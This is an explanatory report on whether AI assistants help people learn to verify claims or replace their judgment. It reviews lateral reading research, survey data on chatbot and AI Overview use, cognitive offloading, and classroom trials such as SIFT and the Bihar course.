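# Can AI assistants teach people to verify information, or do they replace human judgment?

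## Verifying a claim, and the difference between being helped and learning

Verification means finding out whether a claim is true, or a source trustworthy, by consulting evidence beyond the claim or source itself. Journalists, librarians and historians do this as part of their work, and teachers have tried for years to teach it to everyone else. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, readers have also been able to paste a claim into an AI assistant and ask whether it is true. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers, and many now search the web while composing a reply. Researchers disagree about how this affects the people who ask. Someone who gets a good answer may learn something about how to check claims, or may only get into the habit of asking an assistant.

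### What checking involves

Suppose a relative forwards a message saying that the health authorities have pulled a popular children's cough syrup from the shops because it contains a poison. The message links to a website with an official-sounding name.

Somebody who wants to check this claim has to find out who is behind the site. Studying the site itself is of limited help, since anyone can make a page look serious. Professional fact-checkers quickly leave it to see what others have written about it, a habit researchers call lateral reading. Here the search might lead to a shop that sells herbal remedies, which would be a good reason to look elsewhere, though it wouldn't make the claim false.

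Other sources can corroborate a claim only if they do not depend on the original source. If twenty sites all copied the syrup story from the herbal shop, they count as one source. A recall notice from the drug regulator would count as a separate source. So would a statement from the manufacturer, though an admission would be stronger evidence than a denial.

Often the sources then disagree. Perhaps the regulator's notice covers two batches in one country, while a newspaper has reported that the whole brand has been withdrawn. The notice is probably the better guide to which bottles are affected, and the forwarded message exaggerated a true story. The checker also has to stop at some point. Once the notice shows whether the bottle in the cupboard is affected, another hour of reading adds little, and with some claims it is right to stop without knowing whether they are true.

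None of these steps is very hard, but people find them tiring. In *Althea*, a study of an experimental fact-checking assistant with the same name, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) gave eight people aged 20 to 27 a claim to check with ordinary web tools and set aside 10 to 15 minutes for it. Many gave up within five minutes. One complained of "too much information with no clear path forward". The sample is tiny, but three of the volunteers worked in the tech industry and were unlikely to find web searching harder than most people do.

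### Kinds of verification aid

A verification aid is any AI system that helps a person judge a claim. The main kinds differ in how much of the work they take over.

The simplest kind of help is a verdict. On the social network X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok under someone else's post and ask if it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025, mostly about politics, economics and current events.

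A cited summary adds supporting sources to a suggested verdict. The one Churina and colleagues built for their experiment did not show the steps that led from the sources to the verdict. The AI summaries at the top of search results are similar.

Guided search leaves the verdict to the user. In another version of Althea, people chose among four buttons. One fetched background on the source, including its political orientation and its record for factual reporting. Another searched for professional fact-checks. A third split the claim into smaller questions and retrieved evidence for each, and the last presented the strongest arguments for and against the claim. After each retrieval, the interface prompted the user for a provisional judgment. Educators call such support scaffolding if the teacher withdraws it as the learner's skill grows.

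In a dialogue about a claim, an assistant can ask questions that send the user back to the evidence, as a good tutor would, or argue for a conclusion it has already reached. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images over four weeks, with help for part of the time from a chatbot that took the second approach.

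Any of these aids can also vary in when it gives the verdict. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates answer-first designs, which give the verdict before the user records a judgment, from evidence-first designs, which show evidence and require a judgment before revealing the verdict. Trattner points out that requiring a judgment does not guarantee thought, because a user can click an answer without reading anything.

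### How many people use them

About half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. Searching for information is the most common use, reported by 42% of all adults, while 13% get news from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Even more people, six in ten, read the AI summaries in search results, and another tenth aren't sure whether they have.

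Checking a claim is a narrower activity than looking something up, and the figures for it are smaller. Internationally, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Across 45 markets, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Renault and colleagues found that requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X. The publication Indicator reported in *Grok is this true* that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message users sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

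So only a minority of AI use is deliberate checking. But looking something up also affects what a person believes, and more people now use AI to do it. *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a Reuters Institute survey of six countries, found that the share of people who used AI weekly to find information more than doubled in a year, to 24%.

In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, against 19% for search engines. The gap is partly due to how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents did, and nearly half of them reported clicking through always or often. The true figure may well be lower, because people tend to overstate how often they do this in surveys.

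### A better answer, a corrected belief and a skill

A parent who asks an assistant about the cough syrup and learns that the recall covers two batches has a better answer now. Researchers measure this benefit most often, either by comparing the judgments people make with and without the tool or by testing the tool's accuracy alone.

A week later, the parent may still remember the correct version, or may again vaguely believe that the syrup is poisonous. Churina and colleagues call a revised belief about the specific claim object-level learning. The natural way to measure whether it lasts is to ask about the same claim again, but repetition by itself makes a statement seem truer, whether or not it is true. People who encounter a rumour a second time may therefore believe it more just because it is familiar.

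Then the parent gets another message, about a charity or a school closure, and has no assistant to ask. Remembering the facts about cough syrup will not help, because the parent now needs the skill of checking a claim. Churina and colleagues use the word metalearning for absorbing the procedure well enough to apply it to a new claim without guidance. Measuring it requires a test in which people judge new claims without the AI system, preferably after a delay, because an assistant could correct every rumour a person brings to it without making that person any better at judging the next one.

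Studies of all three outcomes need a way to score judgment. Counting how many false claims people reject is a bad one, because a person who believes nothing would get a perfect score. Many researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. If readers rate the credibility of true headlines at 70 out of 100 on average and false ones at 40, their discernment is 30. Suppose the ratings fall to 55 and 25 after a warning about fake news. Belief in the false headlines has dropped by 15 points, but discernment is still 30 because the readers have only become more suspicious of all headlines.

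### Why good practice can leave little behind

Psychologists have good reason not to assume that people who judge claims well with an assistant are learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that separate performance, which a teacher can observe during or right after practice, from learning, a relatively permanent change that carries over to other situations. The two often diverge, and conditions that improve one sometimes harm the other.

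One experiment in their review tested something close to the worry about AI assistants. People practised following a moving target with a joystick, and some had another person physically guide their movements. The guided group did better in training, but six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

Reading shows a similar pattern. In another experiment, students read short passages on subjects like the sun and sea otters, then either read the passage again or tried to recall it without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more. After two days and after a week, the students who had tested themselves remembered more, even though they had recalled only about 70% of the passage and never saw the rest again. A study with lists of 40 words found the same reversal. After a week, people who had studied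 the list five times had forgotten about 75% of what they could recall at five minutes, while people who had studied it once and taken four tests had forgotten about 30%.

Learners are poor judges of what helps them learn. When a researcher asked undergraduates whether it is better to cram or to spread out their studying, 93% chose cramming. The belief that cramming is better is one of the most thoroughly refuted ideas in the psychology of memory. Effort during practice feels like failure, even when it is what psychologists call a "desirable difficulty", meaning one that improves long-term learning.

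Poor scores during practice may also hide learning. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without a reward seemed to learn nothing, but once experimenters put food at the end, the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had received food there all along. These experiments make it unsafe to infer skill from assisted success, but none of them involved judging a rumour, and they can't show that assistants prevent people from acquiring skill.

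### Transfer

Instructors usually want learning to produce both retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skills over time, and transfer as the ability to apply them wherever they are relevant, including in situations unlike the training. For verification, transfer means using what one learned on one set of claims to judge new claims.

People sometimes do better on a test when they have practised something slightly different. In a study that Soderstrom and Bjork recount, some children practised throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, and others practised from two and four feet. When the researchers tested everyone at three feet, the children who had not practised at that distance were more accurate.

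Trattner sorts new claims into three bands by how far they are from the ones already practised. After practice on the cough syrup, near transfer would be checking a message about another recalled medicine, which a regulator's notice can settle. A claim that some diet lowers blood pressure counts as intermediate because it is still about health but calls for evidence from clinical trials. Far transfer would be using the same strategy in another field, such as checking a charity that is asking for money.

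How much transfer a study finds depends on its comparison group. Trattner gives a made-up example in which people who practised with an AI system later judge 70% of new claims correctly without it. People who practised without AI also score 70%, and people who did not practise score 60%. Practising with AI therefore raises scores by ten percentage points compared with no practice, but does not raise them compared with practising without AI.

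### Cognitive offloading

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to read a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Asking an assistant about the syrup is also offloading. A parent who asks for a list of independent sources offloads the search but still has to weigh what the sources say, whereas asking for a verdict offloads nearly all the work.

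Offloading often helps. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), external reminders can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl et al., 2021) distinguishes effects *with* technology, which are mostly gains in speed and accuracy, from effects *of* technology, which are the changes that remain in the user. Much less is known about these lasting changes. People also offload more than they need to, and *Get the unbalance right* (2026) notes that they offload more if an experimenter has previously allowed it. Someone who only wants to know about the syrup may lose nothing by this, but it matters if the person, or the society they vote in, needs the skill to last.

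There are three main views on AI assistants and verification. Some people think assistants can teach users to verify information if they are designed to make users practise the steps. Others think assistants weaken the habit of checking, because people stop practising a skill when a machine does the work for them. Still others think the skill matters less than either group believes, because relying on a good checker is enough.

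## How fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites

Much of today's teaching about verification goes back to a small study of how experts do it. Earlier studies had mostly observed typical users, and found that students trusted whatever Google ranked highest and rarely considered where information came from. Sam Wineburg, an education professor at Stanford University, and Sarah McGrew, then a doctoral student there, wanted to know what skilled people do. In *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), they watched 45 people look at live websites and search the internet while saying aloud what they were thinking.

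### The participants and the tasks

Ten participants were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations. Ten were historians with doctorates who taught at universities in California or Washington State. The other 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford, which rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. The students all reported spending at least four hours a day online. "It's the opposite of a random sample," Wineburg said in Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*. The researchers had assumed that all three groups would do well.

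Each session took about 45 minutes and included six tasks, three of which the paper describes in detail. Participants could click on anything, open new tabs or leave the site, and the researchers kept reminding them to behave as they normally would. The time limits were tight because people seldom spend long on a web page. In an earlier analysis of about 200,000 pages, visitors stayed no more than 70 seconds on 80% of them.

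In the first task, participants had ten minutes to judge two articles about bullying, one from the main American association of pediatricians and one from a small splinter group. They then had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com, a site about wage policy. If they had not reached the website of the institute behind it by then, the researchers told them that somebody else paid for the site and gave them up to three more minutes to find out who. Finally, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit in California. McGrew and a research assistant scored the answers, and they agreed 92% of the time on the roughly one quarter of the data that both scored.

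| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splinter group's page (0 to 2 points) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Main association's page (0 to 2 points) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| minimumwage.com, before the hint (0 to 4 points) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 0:51 | 3:40 | 5:18 |
| Who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4 points) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
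| Time to name the person who paid | 2:08 | 2:01 | 1:42 |

### Two pediatricians' organisations

The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the leading journal in the field. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. It has between 200 and 500 members and one full-time employee. In its article, the College advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils, although bullies target gay and transgender pupils more than most. The page looked like part of an ordinary medical website, with a logo, an abstract and a list of references.

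For each site, participants earned two points for a specific, correct and well-founded description, one for a vague or undecided answer, and none for a wrong one, such as calling the two organisations equally trustworthy. Every fact-checker got full marks on both sites.

One of them, Checker C, spent eight seconds on the College's page and then typed the organisation's name into Google. He read on Wikipedia that it was a socially conservative association, founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry linked to a newspaper article and to critical reports from civil rights groups. After a minute and twenty seconds he went back to the bullying article and stopped at a phrase about not singling out any group, which he now took as a coded reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He had reached this reading in less than two minutes, and said he would never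 have known it from the article alone.

Wineburg and McGrew use the term "taking bearings" for finding out who is behind a web page, and what they want, before reading it closely, much as a hiker checks a compass before setting off into an unfamiliar forest. The usual way to do this is lateral reading, in which the reader leaves the page and looks into its source in other browser tabs. The method is named after the row of tabs. Vertical reading means staying on the page and scrolling up and down it, looking for signs of quality.

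Most of the historians read vertically. Seven of the ten never took bearings, and another did so only after studying the article for four minutes. Half of the historians would not say that one site was more trustworthy than the other. Seven commented on the references at the bottom of the College's page, which one historian said "definitely reinforces my sense that it's a genuine site". Two said that the references were all to academic or professional journals, but four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group.

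The six genuine journal articles should not have reassured anyone much either, because any website can cite a real article that doesn't support its claims. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, had publicly complained that the College took language from one of his books out of context.

The students did worse. Sixty per cent chose the College as the more reliable source, and only three of the 25 worked out how the two organisations differed. Nine never left the College's page. Some liked the bullet points or the lack of advertisements. One thought an address ending in ".org" might mean government funding, and another preferred the College because its article "gave me more information about bullying". Only one student looked up the organisation roughly as a fact-checker would, and that student first spent nearly four minutes reading its article.

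### Who runs minimumwage.com

The page that participants saw on minimumwage.com argued that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and jobs would be harder to find. It linked to reputable newspapers. The site's "About" page called it a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsors "nonpartisan research". Berman and Company, a public relations firm in Washington, had created both the site and the institute. The firm lobbies for restaurants and hotels, which employ many people on low wages, but neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website mentioned the firm.

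Checker A looked at the article for six seconds before she clicked on "About" and found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page and read its description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". A little over half a minute into the task, she opened another tab and searched for the institute. She read the search snippets, passed over the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. There she read that the institute was one of several front groups set up by a PR firm. The entry also quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office.

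At one minute and 27 seconds, Checker A followed the footnote for that quotation to a story by National Public Radio. She searched the page for the institute's name instead of reading the story, and found the passage. Just over two minutes after starting, she had concluded that the institute was not a legitimate research organisation. She went back to minimumwage.com only after that, and now described it as "very legitimate looking" but "advancing an agenda".

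Wineburg and McGrew say that she corroborated the wiki's account. But the wiki had taken its quotation from the radio story, so she had traced the evidence to its origin without finding a second source. Checking the quotation was sensible, since anyone can misquote a reporter, but a second reporter's findings would have been better. On average, the fact-checkers visited six sites before deciding.

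Participants had to name Berman and Company to get the full four points. Those who found the institute but accepted its self-description got two, and those who judged the site by its appearance got none. All ten fact-checkers eventually traced the site to the firm or its founder, Richard Berman, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

Some historians tried to read laterally but failed. Historian K typed the site's name into Google without quotation marks and with a misplaced space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another page of results from the same organisation and gave up. She then went back to the site to assess the quality of its research, a task she was used to.

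Four fifths of the students spent none of the first five minutes checking who was behind the site. A future chemical engineer played with an interactive map of state wage rates for two minutes, longer than he had spent on the article. The students' average time of 5:18, which includes those who needed the hint, implies that many of them found the institute within a minute or two of being told to look. They could find it easily enough but had not thought to search for it. The PR firm was harder to find, and most students never found it, even with the hint.

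### A lawsuit on which the students were fastest

In *Vergara v. California*, nine school students sued the state over rules protecting teachers' jobs. News reports often described them as young people taking on a powerful union, and left out that David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had paid for their lawyers through Students Matter, an organisation he founded. Participants read one such report on paper, learned that the legal bill exceeded a million dollars, and had to find out who paid it.

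On average, the undergraduates named Welch about 26 seconds sooner than the fact-checkers. Times varied by around a minute or more within each group, so the difference may be due to chance. Scores depended on the quality of the evidence. Participants earned one point for finding Welch's name on one questionable site, three for finding it in a reputable source, and four if another source confirmed the reputable one. Fifteen of the 25 students scored two or less, while all but one of the fact-checkers scored three or four.

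Student 17 took 34 seconds to open a site about the trial, see Welch's name and accept it. He didn't mention that a teachers' union on the other side of the dispute had made the site. The union was right about Welch, but the student had no way of knowing that and would have accepted a wrong name just as quickly.

Checker D took 50 seconds to find the name. She spent nearly 20 of them on the results page, reading the extracts and web addresses before clicking on anything. She skipped the union's site and the first three results, which all belonged to Students Matter. Then she opened Wikipedia and articles from three news organisations in background tabs, found Welch's name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. Fact-checkers can leave a website quickly but still scan a page of search results before choosing which one to open, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

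Historian N never identified Welch as the funder of the case. He used Wikipedia only to reach the original court papers, then searched them for nearly three minutes. That would have been a good way to start researching a book about the case, but the funder's name was not in them. He then went to the Students Matter website, where he recognised the lead lawyer's name. When his time ran out, he could say only that the legal team had a lot of money.

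### Why good readers went wrong

Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, describe how a historian handed an old document glances at the text, then jumps to the bottom to see who wrote it and when. This is close to what the fact-checkers did, but the historians looked for the answers on the page itself, where a website's owner decides what to say about its author, purpose and references. The owner has much less control over what other people write elsewhere. In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg called it "a colossal waste of time" to read a web page carefully before knowing who produced it and why.

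Psychologists call one of these mistakes the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging what something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. The College's page resembled a medical website, so people treated it as one. Many colleges encourage this habit by giving students checklists that ask whether a page names an author, cites sources and looks up to date. A front group can easily pass such a test, and none of the fact-checkers used one.

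Lateral reading also draws on a good deal of knowledge. The fact-checkers knew where many publications stood politically and that a nonprofit can still serve a business's interests. They understood that companies design pages to rank highly in searches, so they often scanned the whole first page of results and sometimes the second and third. They also knew how to search for an exact phrase and open several links without losing their place.

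Most of the students had no trouble opening tabs or telling the *New York Times* from the *National Enquirer*, but this knowledge was not enough without the habit of using it. The study cannot show how well the habit works without the knowledge, because the fact-checkers had both. Some fact-checkers covered politics for a living and may have come across Berman's other front groups before.

### How far the findings hold

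Ten people is a small group, and two of the ten historians read much like the fact-checkers. Historians H and S left the College's page within half a minute and soon worked out its politics, and on minimumwage.com they opened new tabs almost at once. Wineburg and McGrew accept that a sample two or three times as large might have given different results, but I would not expect the gap on the College's page to disappear.

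The choice of websites matters more, because two of the three tasks involved an organisation whose name or description hid its real character. Lateral reading works best against this kind of deception and would help less with an honest author who had made a mistake. The scoring also somewhat favoured the fact-checkers' habits, since a student who gave the correct name from a partisan site lost three of the four points.

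Historians can do well on other kinds of question. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew compared how fact-checkers, historians and students researched a disputed claim about history, and found successful approaches among both the fact-checkers and the historians. Wineburg himself told Education Week that lateral reading "isn't a cure-all".

The study appeared in an academic journal two years later as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), but nobody seems to have repeated its comparison of the three groups on unfamiliar websites. The Digital Inquiry Group, which grew out of the Stanford research group, lists many later publications about students and teaching, but none that repeats the comparison. The evidence that fact-checkers do better, and that lateral reading is the reason, therefore still comes mainly from the study's ten fact-checkers. There is more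 evidence for the finding about students. A year before the study, the same researchers tested 7,804 students from middle school to college, and Stanford University reports that online information easily fooled them.

### When an AI answer heads the results

The participants in 2017 saw pages of links, but Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for some searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Checker A, who typed in an organisation's name, would probably still get just a list of links, while somebody who asked "who is behind minimumwage.com?" would be more likely to get a summary.

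That summary might well name the PR firm immediately, whereas the successful students in 2017 took nearly seven minutes to identify it. But it would not have helped the many students who never thought to ask.

A summary also does part of the work that Checker D did on the results page, because Google's system has already chosen and combined the sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible on average than the other results on the first page, but nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear among those results. The researchers also split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4% conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7% did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve.

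People rarely click on the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

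In browsing data, stopping at the search results might look like click restraint, but Checker D delayed clicking in order to choose better, and then opened four pages. Most everyday searches, however, are not attempts to verify anything, and a person who wanted a recipe or a football score may have had no reason to open a page.

People who saw summaries had also typed different searches from people who didn't, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the summaries reduced clicking. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect in a field experiment. According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, while users were no more satisfied.

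In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 36 mostly young and highly educated adults as they did ten search tasks on imitation Google pages. On average, they looked at the AI summary for 27 seconds and at the ordinary results for 15, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. When asked afterwards which they trusted more, 15 chose the ordinary results, 12 chose the summary, and six were undecided or saw no difference. Eight said the summary needed checking, and some said they had used the ordinary results to check it.

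Some people say they read laterally from an AI summary. The experiment can't show how many would open the cited sources, because the researchers had removed the links from the summaries. That may be why a few participants complained that the AI did not cite its sources. The tasks also left out health and politics, where people have more reason to check.

### When the AI answer is the source

Lateral reading starts with finding out who is behind a page. This works less well on a chatbot's answer, because looking up the company that made the chatbot reveals little about whether a particular answer is right. The reader has to check the answer's claims or go to the pages it cites.

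Students seem to judge chatbot answers much as the Stanford undergraduates judged the College's website. Wineburg and Ziv describe a pilot study in which students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student was impressed that it "touches on everything you could think of to ask", and another that it was detailed. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so this is only an early sign.

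A study of younger children found similar results. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) observed middle-school pupils using ChatGPT for science investigations. AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap* reports that the 63 pupils, all in France, rated as clear and useful 71.4% of the answers that experts considered poor, and that only 22% of the pupils asked any follow-up questions. Children of that age may know too little science to spot a poor answer.

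*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) reports the closest equivalent to the Stanford sessions with an AI search tool, Perplexity. Researchers recorded university students' screens as they searched, then interviewed them. They noted whether students used the cited sources to support or test Perplexity's answers, and whether students asked follow-up questions. Students who received prompts to reflect asked more follow-up questions.

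Researchers have directly observed professionals less often, but surveys show that most now use AI. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% of fact-checking organisations said they had built AI tools into their work, and 5.1% did not use AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Research and information gathering was the most common use, at 77.4%. Most organisations expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share that expected it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

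Interviews gave similar results. The 29 fact-checkers whom Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* thought that AI systems that write notes on misleading posts could support professional fact-checking but not replace it. Local journalists may be more hopeful. Earlier surveys had found that few journalists considered using AI to verify content, but those studied in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) planned to do so, partly because they expected the tools to become more accurate.

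*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an AI tool that *New York Times* reporters used to search the files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein released in January 2026. Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the tool 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of the reports it wrote contributed to published articles. The newspaper told reporters not to trust the tool's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check every finding against the cited documents and add their own reporting. Checker A had treated SourceWatch in much the same way, as a quick route to a source she could check.

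## What happens when verification is taught in classrooms and communities

Fact-checkers' habits would be of little use to other people if learning them took years in a newsroom. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have tried to teach these habits, or similar ones, to American students and Indian schoolchildren in only a few hours and without AI. Their results give some idea of what an AI assistant would have to match.

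### The SIFT routine

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy educator, condensed the fact-checkers' methods into a routine called SIFT, named after its four steps. *Stop* means pausing before reading on or sharing, especially if a post provokes strong feelings, and asking whether the source is familiar. *Investigate the source* means finding out who is behind it, often by searching for its name and "Wikipedia". *Find better coverage* means looking for a trustworthy report of the same claim on a news search page or a fact-checking site. *Trace* means following a quotation, statistic or picture to where it first appeared. A reverse image search helps do this for photographs by listing other pages that carry the same picture.

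A parent who received the message about the cough syrup might stop at the word "poison", discover that a herbal shop ran the site, and search the news for a recall. The search would probably lead to the regulator's notice before the parent had read much of the original page. People can skip steps or change their order. Some AI tools now follow the same routine.

SIFT grew out of an earlier set of instructions that Caulfield called "moves". Students learned to look for trusted work on the topic, find the original, investigate the source, and start over if a search led nowhere. They also learned to make a habit of checking their emotions, since people share upsetting posts more readily.

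### Lateral reading in American classrooms

The American Association of State Colleges and Universities brought these moves to eleven colleges through its Digital Polarization Initiative. One of them, a large open-admissions public university in the northeastern United States, ran a controlled test in a first-year civics course. Four instructors each taught at least one class with the new material and at least one without it, so the results could not just reflect who had the better teacher. The 136 students in the new classes had three sessions on the moves, three sessions practising them on stories about immigration, and three homework assignments. The other 94 students took the usual course.

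Before and after the lessons, students judged four online items, some accurate and some not, and explained their reasoning. They earned one point for commenting on an item, three for checking other sources but reaching the wrong conclusion, and four for checking other sources and reaching the right one. Both groups started at about 1.2 points. In the tenth week of term, the trained students averaged 2.22 and the others 1.15. Trained students got full marks on about one problem in four, and the others on almost none.

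That is a large improvement, but 39% of the trained students still didn't get full marks on any problem. Those who attempted more homework did better, which may mean that the practice helped, or only that diligent students do more homework and also score higher.

In *College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources in an online course*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules on judging sources to an online nutrition course at a state university in the summer of 2020. Students watched instructional videos, evaluated websites themselves, and then watched a recording of a researcher evaluating the same sites. One of the practice articles came from a self-described "pro-science" consumer group that takes money from companies with a stake in the rules on food and drink.

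The lessons used examples about nutrition, but the test covered social and political topics, so students could not pass it by remembering which nutrition sites were bad. The 87 students who completed the study raised their average score from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. In one task they had to judge a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and had received money from fossil fuel companies. Only three students looked beyond the site before the lessons, compared with 67 afterwards. The number who thought that a ".org" address made the site reliable fell from 23 to seven.

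But only 36 of those 67 students correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 left the page to check the site, then either trusted it or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Opening a new tab is the easy part of lateral reading, and people who search without being taught how can even end up believing a false story more strongly. The study also had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

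*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest American trial, held in a Midwestern school district where every high school student takes a government course. Teachers gave 271 students six lessons over about three months, while 228 students in comparison classes followed the normal curriculum. The researchers assigned whole groups of students to either the lessons or the normal curriculum, which is practical in schools but makes the result less certain than the number of students suggests.

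The third lesson teaches students that searching can raise their trust in a source as well as lower it. The teacher shows the website of the Against Malaria Foundation and pretends to judge it by its looks, pointing to the ".com" address, plain design and red donation tabs. Groups of students then look it up elsewhere and find that the charity is respected and that an independent evaluator rates it highly. Next, they see an authoritative-looking post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows that American regulators had repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products.

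An earlier pilot with 441 students at a West Coast school had led Wineburg and colleagues to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading. This seems sensible, since students still had plenty to learn even after the final version. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that the trained students doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. The students in the nutrition course finished with a similar score, 54%.

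### Four sessions in Bihar

These American students all had computers, and all three studies tested them within the same course or term. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial without these limitations in Bihar, India's poorest state. The trial enrolled 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Only 19% used the internet, and about one in nine owned a phone.

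The researchers randomly chose about half of the villages for a course on misinformation. Pupils in the other villages took a course in conversational English, so both groups gave up the same amount of time and met the same number of classmates. Families signed up before anyone knew which village would get which course. A state agency that many families trusted offered both courses, with a certificate at the end. Its staff visited households to remind them about the next class.

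The misinformation course had four sessions of about 90 minutes, spread over some 14 weeks. Pupils first learned what misinformation is and what harm it does, then how media bias and their own biases work. The third session covered judging sources, checking claims and deciding what to share. In the last, pupils practised talking to relatives about false claims, with one playing a child and another a parent who repeats a rumour at dinner. Each session reviewed earlier material, and pupils took home assignments and summary sheets. Nearly all the examples concerned health.

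In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked pupils to rate the accuracy of four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. In the comparison group, 55% believed the false claim that exorcism can treat snake bites. Pupils from villages with the course were better at telling true claims from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st or 62nd.

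This estimate includes pupils who skipped classes, because it compares everyone by the course they were assigned to (an intent-to-treat effect). Only about half of the pupils attended all four sessions, so the effect on those who came regularly was probably larger.

The course also improved how pupils judged sources and which claims they said they would share, by 0.21 standard deviations each. It made them less inclined to rely on alternative medicine for serious illness. But they were no better than the comparison group at explaining the biases they had studied in the second session, so apparently they could use some of what they had learned without being able to explain it.

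About four months after the course, interviewers phoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils. The advantage on health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations. India had held a general election since the course, so the interviewers added political stories that had gone viral during the campaign. The course had avoided politics because the government was a partner, but pupils who took it were still 0.31 standard deviations better at judging these stories than those who had not. This is good evidence that the skills transferred, because no teacher could have discussed those stories in class.

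The interviewers also questioned one parent or guardian of each pupil. Parents of pupils who had taken the course judged health claims better by 0.27 standard deviations, about as large an effect as among the pupils. The parents more likely learned particular facts about health from the handouts or from conversations at home than a general skill, which they would be unlikely to pick up that well from a child's homework. The researchers found no robust effect on the parents' other answers.

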